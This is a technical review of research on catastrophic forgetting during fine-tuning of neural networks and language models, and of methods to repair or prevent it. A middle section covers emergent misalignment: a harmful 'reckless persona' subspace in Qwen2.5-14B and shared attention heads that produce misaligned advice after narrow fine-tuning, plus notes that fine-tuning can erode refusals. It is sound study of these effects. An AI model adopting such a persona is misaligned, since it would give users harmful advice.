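Test scores and KL divergence compare a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. To find out what produces the change, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Activations differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A language model keeps a list of activations for each token, and each layer adds to the numbers in that list. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, the list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

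### Directions and interventions

A direction in activation space is a list of numbers, one for each activation, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Its dot product with the activations shows how strongly the direction is present. For example, if the activations are h = (3, 1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h removes the direction, leaving (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is zero. Adding 2v to h instead strengthens the direction and gives (4.2, 2.6). Later layers then use the edited activations. Several directions together define a subspace, which researchers can remove or add in the same way.

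A direction in a network's activations may be active whenever the model misbehaves without causing the misbehaviour, because it may represent something that accompanies it, such as a casual style. Removing the direction gives stronger evidence. If that stops the misbehaviour and removing a random direction does not, the direction helps to cause it, though other parts of the network may too. If a repair restores a lost ability, that is evidence that the network still contained it, provided that the repair did not supply the ability itself.

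### What fine-tuned copies have in common

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied what image networks gain from pretraining on ImageNet by cutting the target images into square blocks and shuffling them. This destroys shapes but keeps the overall mix of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the relative accuracy gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the gain came from reusing visual features. But the pretrained networks learned much faster than randomly initialized ones even when the blocks were single pixels. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the speedup to simple statistics of the pixel values. The scale of the pretrained weights, which Raghu and colleagues had linked to faster learning, could also contribute.

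In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained network on clip art and trained two other networks on it from random weights. The distance between the two networks' weights was 178 for the pretrained pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch. The pretrained pair also made similar mistakes, and networks with weights partway between the two worked well. Mixing the weights of two networks trained from scratch gave poor results, even if both had started from the same random weights. These are correlations, but they suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the original network in place. An ability that has disappeared from a model's answers might therefore still exist inside it.

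### Hidden first, erased later

A different prompt can bring back an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. In 2024 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. Suppose both tasks are equally likely before the model gets a prompt, and the prompt fits the old task four times as well as the new one. The odds of the old task are then 4 to 1, or 80%. If fine-tuning makes the new task 20 times as likely as the old one before the prompt, the same prompt gives the old task odds of 4 to 20, or about 17%. A prompt that fits the old task 100 times as well would raise the odds to 100 to 20, or about 83%.

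Since most fine-tuning data are in English, Kotha and colleagues tried translating prompts into other languages. They found that this could make fine-tuned models respond like their pretrained versions again. Translating a prompt does not change a model's weights, so the abilities that seemed lost after fine-tuning must have survived in them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a way that fine-tuning can hide facts. They pretrained a small network on invented biographies of people in two groups, A and B, and gave each group its own half of the possible answers, such as home towns. They then fine-tuned the network on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly returned even though the fine-tuning data included nothing about group A, and then slowly declined.

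The collapse came from a shift in scores common to all the facts. Suppose the correct answer for someone in group A is Boston, with a score of 5, and the highest-scoring answer from the other half is Lima, with 3. Early fine-tuning raises the scores of all the answers in Lima's half by, say, 4, so the network now answers Lima. But Boston still has the highest score in its own half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

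The network's normalisation step explains why recall returned. It fixes the overall size of the activations, so a large shift shared across facts shrinks the differences between them. This does little harm while the network is only learning which half the new answers come from. Once it has learned the individual new facts, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and further training reduces it.

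Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a released language model with about a billion weights. They used singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Removing the strongest pattern from each change restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Without this edit, the old facts came back only when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, and stayed hidden after training on real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the shift remained useful for the product facts, because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company that makes it.

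Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found the same order of events in networks trained on an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The networks soon stopped producing the other half, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in their input only after orders of magnitude more training.

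Tripling the learning rate made the networks stop producing the old rules about three times sooner, but made them lose the internal representations about nine times sooner. One would expect this if the first change comes from updates that point in a consistent direction and the second from updates that point in random directions. Steps of size 1 cover a distance of 100 in 100 steps if they all point the same way, but take about 10,000 steps if their directions are random. With steps of size 3, these numbers fall to about 33 and 1,100.

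The pattern also appeared in a small model that learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It had almost stopped writing in French long before the 100th update, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about the 100th. The model recovered French immediately when Luo and colleagues added it back before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily when they added it back later. The speed of relearning, one of the two measures in Robert French's 1999 review, can therefore suggest intact knowledge early in fine-tuning and real loss later.

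Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss to accumulated noise, whereas Palit and colleagues found that the network's answers about old facts drift towards its answers about similar new facts. Both explanations may be right, since the teams studied different kinds of data. The evidence for a long delay is weaker in larger models. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, Luo and colleagues found the delay only in some cases.

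### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a model using only its weights from before and after fine-tuning. They treat the change in each weight matrix as a few strong patterns that serve the new task, plus random noise from training on small batches. For a square matrix, they keep every pattern whose singular value is more than 2.858 times the median singular value and discard the rest. If the singular values are 9, 4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median is 1.0, so only the first two patterns remain.

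They tested this on two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. They ran each fine-tuned model on nine tests of other abilities, which gave 126 comparisons. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of them. The repair recovered an average of 80.9% of those losses. It also kept 73.1% of the gains fine-tuning had produced on other tests, and 97.3% of the accuracy on the target task. Mixing the old and new weights in a fixed proportion recovered 76.3% of the losses but kept only 55.8% of the gains.

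In the worst case, training a Qwen model on medical questions lowered its score on GSM8K's school math word problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. Discarding part of the update raised the score to about 82%, which shows that most of the damage came from changes that were hardly needed for the medical task. It doesn't prove that the damaged model still contained the math skill, because the repair partly restored the original weights, which did contain it.

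*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small extra network that corrects the activations just before the output layer. A gate applies the correction to general prompts and largely switches it off for prompts from the fine-tuning domain. A second network, the generator, produces the correction for each new model from a record of how fine-tuning has changed that model's activations on 150 unlabelled prompts.

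Each repair therefore needs little data, but training the generator takes much more. Tang and colleagues used nine other fine-tuned copies of the same base model and labelled examples of general tasks. They report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score. That figure is not the share of the loss that the repair recovered, since the damaged models had kept most of the base score too. These averages, calculated from their results, cover 15 tests and three fine-tuned models for each base:

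| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 50% |

Some of the recovery may be new learning. Fine-tuning Qwen on DROP's reading questions barely lowered its general average, from 63.3 to 63.1. The repair then raised it to 66.7, above the original model's score, so the labelled examples probably taught the generator something useful for the tests. HyperRepair is therefore a practical repair, but it is weak evidence that the old abilities were still in the network after fine-tuning.

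### Tokens missing from the new data

Repair after training hardly helped in another setting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued training language models on Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. They traced much of the damage to the output embeddings, a matrix with one row of weights for each token. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final activations.

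In five of six models, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients throughout training prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, without reducing how much Korean the models learned. These weights mostly belong to tokens that are rare in the new text. Freezing the corresponding weights in the input embeddings made almost no difference. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of where forgetting occurs than measuring which weights moved furthest.

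When a token is not the correct next one, training pushes its row slightly away from the current activations. A token that never appears in the new text gets only these pushes. They are tiny, but the usual optimiser, Adam, enlarges them. Leaving aside weight decay, it changes each weight by

η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant. When the gradient keeps the same sign, m is about as large as √v, so the weight moves by almost η however small the gradient is.

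Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ only for the output embeddings. For an output weight with √v = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a fairly typical value in their models, this reduces the step from 83% of η to 0.05%. A weight with √v = 10⁻⁴ would still take a step of half of η. The change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. That range excludes an eighth model, the smallest, which collapsed at the learning rate that was best for learning Korean. The benefit was also unreliable in a model with 410 million weights, where two of six runs recovered little and learned less Korean.

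Editing the rows after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. To explain this, Han and colleagues separate the drift the rows share from the other changes in the same matrix. Undoing only the other changes increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, so those changes had apparently been compensating for the drift. An edit that removes the drift after training leaves those changes in place, though the drift they offset is gone.

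This is consistent with Abro and Tahir's better results. They edited whole weight updates, not just one shared drift, and their fine-tuning tasks were in English. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers instead removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other.

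The new text partly predicts how much a model will forget. Han and colleagues measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the model with 410 million weights, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 in units of loss. For a given model, the share ranked new datasets correctly by how much forgetting they caused, but it could not predict how much different models would forget.

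### A persona that precedes fine-tuning

The internal evidence on emergent misalignment concerns a change in how the model behaves in general. If narrow training on bad answers strengthens a harmful persona the model can already represent, the change should spread wherever that persona affects its answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, starting before any harmful fine-tuning.

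Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Repeating this with many answers gave four main persona directions for each of four subjects, including code. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Directions for writing style overlapped even more between subjects, but the shared persona directions lay mostly outside the shared style directions.

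Nadaf then intervened on the persona directions and on random ones:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers, persona directions | Misaligned answers, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during harmful fine-tuning (27.7% without removal) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the untouched model, at the highest dose with coherent answers | 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Removed from the weight gradient (26.7% without removal) | 26.6% | – |

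The first two rows are strong evidence that these directions can cause broad misalignment in this model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The edit may have prevented it from representing any bad character, and Nadaf ran no test that could rule this out.

The third row shows that the weights don't necessarily have to change along a direction found in the activations. This may be because a small update to an early layer can alter the input to a later one, whose existing weights then produce the persona. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the runs with a filtered gradient trained only two kinds of weight matrix, while the activation runs trained seven.

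Timing also mattered. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it was answering eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Editing the weights after training also failed in Nadaf's tests. After one such edit, adding the persona directions brought misalignment back at the same dose as before, so the edit had at most hidden the tendency.

The gradients partly support the idea that the implied intention of the training data matters. The first update on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first update on the same code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update on harmless chat had a larger effect than either, relative to its size. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching-material models 4.5%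 to 8.0%. So in this model, the small initial difference did not lead to the difference in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that produce misaligned answers. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they put the output of one attention head at a time into the original model. They ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers.

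Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, even one such match would be very unlikely. But the copies shared their starting weights, and these heads might change a lot in any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir could have tested this by ranking the heads of a copy they fine-tuned on good medical advice, but they used that copy only to check the effects of replacing heads.

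In the more informative replacement experiment, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each misaligned copy's top five heads with those from the original model as the copy generated text. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
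| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, but they are not its only source, especially in the medical copy. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, another copy's outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly a model preferred misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in each copy, although these tests used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the medical copy.

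### Beyond a few open models

The results on forgetting cover several model families, but those on persona directions and shared heads come from two sizes of Qwen2.5, both fine-tuned with LoRA. Nadaf cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during full fine-tuning reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. But when they instead pushed a model with 7 billion weights away from the direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push. Nadaf started from a model that could already follow instructions, so the persona directions could have come from pretraining or later training. Nobody has repeated these interventions in the far larger open models where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most consistently.

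## Trials of methods to prevent forgetting

Abro and Tahir repaired models after fine-tuning had damaged them, but other researchers try to prevent the damage during training. A fair trial compares methods at equal performance on the new task, as *RL's Razor* does for SFT and RL. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning gains 15 points on a new task and loses 8 on old ones, while a new method gains 5 and loses 2. Ordinary fine-tuning might also have lost only 2 points if stopped after gaining 5.

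Researchers should tune the learning rate and amount of training separately for each method, including ordinary fine-tuning. Early stopping can also be a strong baseline, and it limited emergent misalignment in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. Researchers should report how much computing each method uses, since a method that takes four times as long has to beat ordinary fine-tuning with four times as many, smaller steps. They should also test abilities that the method had no data to protect. For example, a model that trains on old web text may still be good at predicting web text but no longer refuse harmful requests.

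### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, an early and influential method, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − a_i)².

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B.
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and a_i is its value at the end of task A.
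- F_i estimates how much weight i matters to task A. It is an average squared gradient, and near a minimum it approximates the curvature of A's loss.
- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1 to the loss if F_i is 8, but only 0.01 if F_i is 0.08. Training can therefore change weights that matter little for task A without adding much to the loss.

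Kirkpatrick and colleagues made several tasks from one set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each. Ordinary training on a second task ruined performance on the first. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With the weighted penalty, the network learned three tasks in turn and stayed accurate on all of them. The weighted penalty also let a single agent learn several Atari games, although it scored lower than separate networks trained on one game each.

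The importance estimates were imperfect. Adding noise only where they predicted no effect still lowered the agent's score. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that the method reduces forgetting on digit tasks and slightly slows new learning.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to LoRA's added weights. This preserved about 4 percentage points more of the old performance than plain LoRA did. For a language model, someone has to find data that represent what it learned in pretraining, and the penalty worked better when those data were broader.

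### Replay text from the model itself

Bethune and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by mixing in 1% of pretraining data, but developers who download a model seldom have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues, in *Forgetting in Language Models*, have the model generate a substitute. They freeze a copy before fine-tuning, sample text from it, and minimise

L = L_new + λ · L_replay.

L_new is the next-token loss on the new data. For L_replay, they tried both the next-token loss on the generated text and D(original‖fine-tuned), the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on that text. Both losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL version is less noisy. If the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the next-token loss uses only the sampled word, while the KL divergence uses both probabilities.

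In the smallest test, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on earlier tasks. When the model also trained on old problems generated by a frozen copy of itself, it forgot none of the earlier tasks.

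Marek and colleagues then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it used generated text or real pretraining data. Next-token replay was only slightly worse.

The most realistic test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, this chat model generated text like its pretraining data, including the start of a scientific paper and some Python code. A KL penalty on such text almost eliminated the decline on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data, from OLMo 3. But next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning,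 perhaps because the model was learning a second unfamiliar kind of text.

These three tests can't show whether the model still followed instructions or refused harmful requests. Because the replay text resembled pretraining data, it may have done little to protect behaviour the model later learned from conversations.

### The capacity limit and high learning rates

Replay also requires a network with spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. The model pretrained on less text improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. For the other model, a stronger penalty preserved more English but reduced how much Spanish it learned. A model of this size can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information, at the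 usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

Capacity isn't the only possible explanation, since the work on sharpness found that long pretraining can also make a model more fragile. But a small model trained on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving could not reach a low loss on both languages, even without fine-tuning, which is good evidence for a capacity limit. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less, though replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

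Some small models in practical use were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. It is uncertain whether they reach the same limit, because most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights.

When a model has enough capacity, replay can also save time. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss. With replay, the 6-million-weight models could learn Spanish at a high rate and still forget little English, probably because the replayed text in each batch keeps correcting the drift caused by large steps. In most of the experiments, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the batch of new data, so each step trained on about 25% more text. Generating that text and running the frozen copy take additional compute.

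### Other uses of replay

Replay can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang gave models with 150 million weights only 4 million tokens of target data, consisting of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into fine-tuning lowered the loss on the new task as much as having up to 1.87 times the target data would have. In 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few updates and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. It no longer helped when three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining. Replay also makes fine-tuning longer, because covering the same new data takes twice as many steps if half of them use old data.

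Developers who have stored examples from earlier tasks can choose when to replay each one. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each old example a score that decays after every replay, and decays faster if the model's loss on it is high. Examples with low scores are replayed more often, while the gaps between replay sessions grow, as in spaced revision for students. After training on 11 tasks in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0% on GSM8K's school mathematics without replay, 70.6% with replay at fixed intervals and 74.8% with the adaptive schedule. Replay at fixed intervals therefore achieved most of the improvement.

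Training with the adaptive schedule took about 5% longer than with fixed replay. The evidence for it is also inconsistent. Lu and colleagues seem to report the same comparison of schedules in two tables, but the average accuracy of their adaptive schedule is 89.1% in one and 78.5% in the other.

### Conflicting results on LoRA

LoRA requires no old data, and many developers already use it to save memory. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, searching for the best learning rate for each method. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, LoRA scored 22.4% on HumanEval's programming tasks and full fine-tuning scored 26.3%. On three tests of common sense and science, used to measure forgetting, LoRA averaged 61.7% and full fine-tuning averaged 54.5%.

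After training on programming questions and answers, a large version of LoRA, with 256 columns in its matrix B, matched full fine-tuning's best score of about 50% and forgot less. But after training on mathematical web pages, the two methods did about equally well on the old tests, and LoRA's best GSM8K score was only 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning.

In Marek and colleagues' run with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less and forgot more. This conflicts with Biderman and colleagues' results less than it seems to, because Marek and colleagues also trained on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues found no clear advantage for LoRA. Marek and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The LoRA run with 205 million weights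 was therefore probably poorly tuned, which would explain why it learned less.

A low learning rate doesn't easily explain LoRA's extra forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task, except in some cases at high learning rates. Both studies measured forgetting by how well models still predicted ordinary text, so the choice of measure probably isn't the cause. The cause might be model size or the length of training. Marek and colleagues trained until the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise, and LoRA may have taken many more steps to reach that point at such a low rate. Repeating the run with a separately tuned rate for LoRA would test part of this explanation.

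### Learning rates that follow the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, reduce forgetting by changing only the learning rate. They prove that, for small steps, one update can raise the loss on old tasks by at most about

C · η · √L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch and C is a constant. At a fixed rate, this limit is highest when the new data are hardest for the model, usually at the start. They therefore set η = κ/√L, using a running average of the loss and a cap on η. If κ is 0.00001, the rate is 0.000005 at a loss of 4 and 0.00002 at a loss of 0.25. (Han and colleagues' optimiser change for rare tokens also works by shrinking selected steps.)

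The proof gives only an upper limit on the damage, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments. In one, Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors:

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four old tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 |
| Equal penalty on moving any weight | 83.5% | −5.4 |
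| Averaging with the original weights | 82.5% | −15.7 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3% | +0.1 |

Across two models and three tasks, the loss-adaptive rate reduced the total decline by 93%, and performance on the new tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. In that total, gains on some old tests offset losses on others. For example, on the same facts, Llama-3-8B's average fell by 1.2 points, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 4.2.

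Prashant and colleagues tuned the competing methods too, but they chose each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on the new task. A slightly less accurate checkpoint might have forgotten much less. The low constant rate might also have done better with more steps. Still, the adaptive rate beat LoRA and the equal penalty by a large margin. It also reduced the drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 13.9 points to 2.6, though the model's stated confidence still became less reliable. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights.

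### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging mixes each fine-tuned weight with its original value. It needs no data and almost no computation, but its results vary widely. In Abro and Tahir's tests, a fixed mixture recovered 76.3% of the losses. In Prashant and colleagues' tests, averaging did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, both in Qwen and in Llama-3-8B, which lost 20.2 points instead of 9.0. This is unexpected, because a mixture would normally perform somewhere between the two models it combines. Prashant and colleagues may have averaged a more heavily fine-tuned model than the one in the table's first row, or the intermediate weights may have worked badly. Harmon and colleagues also found in their audit that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

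### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model can't control how others will fine-tune it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to make abilities more durable during the original RL training. Instead of the average reward, they maximise the lowest average reward that any model within a certain KL divergence could get. In practice, this means maximising

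−c · ln(average of e^(−r/c)),

where r is the reward for an answer and a smaller c puts more weight on bad answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85. With c = 0.2, however, it scores only 0.37 on the robust objective, and the first scores 0.8. Later fine-tuning could easily make the second model's bad answers more common, whereas the first has no bad answers to amplify.

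Ordinary and robust RL both brought a Qwen model to about 73% on MATH500. After further fine-tuning on code, the ordinary version's MATH500 score fell to 42.3% and the best robust version's to 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on programming, so the robust version had not simply learned less code. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried seven values of c for the robust method, which gave it more chances to do well, but six of the seven beat ordinary RL by more than 10 points.

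Robust training also preserved more refusals of harmful requests after models trained on general instructions or school mathematics. The protection seems limited to the rewarded behaviour. When the reward was for safety and helpfulness, Mistral models trained with either method fell to 24.4% on the coding benchmark HumanEval after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### Self-distillation

On-policy training often limits forgetting, but RL requires a reward, and many developers have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which also has an example answer in its prompt, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Rethinking On-Policy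 Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher gets feedback, such as error messages, instead of an example answer.

On a set of software-tool tasks, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% without examples and 100% with examples in the prompt. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The prompted model was therefore an accurate teacher that stayed fairly close to the student.

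Self-distillation let one model learn science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn while keeping its earlier skills. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model lost much of each skill when it began learning the next. In another test, models learned about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after their pretraining. On questions that relied on this knowledge indirectly, the model trained with self-distillation scored 98% and the one trained with SFT scored 80%.

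Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to training on the student's own answers. But the teacher's closeness to the original model may also explain it, and Piskorz and colleagues found that the source of the training text made little difference to forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained the student on text from the same teacher, it did worse on tool use, but that comparison measured performance on the new task, not forgetting.

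The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion weights, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its prompt, but it beat SFT by 4 points in a model with 7 billion weights and by 7 points in one with 14 billion. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher even when their prompts contained no text to refer to. It was also difficult to use the method to teach a model to write out its reasoning if the model did not already do so.

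### Choosing a method

The benefits in this table come from different models and tasks, so they do not show which methods work better. Developers can combine several methods.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Benefit in trials | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old data or a substitute | Storing old weights and their importance | One network kept several digit tasks | Misjudges the importance of some weights |
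| Self-generated replay with a KL penalty | No old data | About 25% more training text, plus generation and a frozen copy | Almost no decline on knowledge tests at 1 billion weights | Small, heavily pretrained models run out of capacity |
| Replay of general text | Pretraining data or similar text | More training steps | Can improve the new task too | Poorly matched text can increase forgetting |
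| Adaptive replay | Stored examples from old tasks | 3–5% more time than fixed replay | 4 points more than fixed replay on GSM8K | Inconsistent evidence for the schedule |
| LoRA | No old data | Less memory, but often slower training | Less forgetting after training on code | Learns less from large datasets; little benefit in mathematics |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | No old data | A search for the base rate | 93% smaller total decline | Confidence still becomes less reliable |
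| Weight averaging | Original weights | Almost none | Recovered 76.3% of losses in one trial | Did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning in another |
| Robust RL before release | Prompts and a reward | No more computation than ordinary RL | 22 points more on MATH500 after code training | Did not protect programming when the reward was for safety |
| Self-distillation | Example answers | 2.5 times the computation of SFT | Learned three skills in turn and kept them | Worse than SFT at 3 billion weights |
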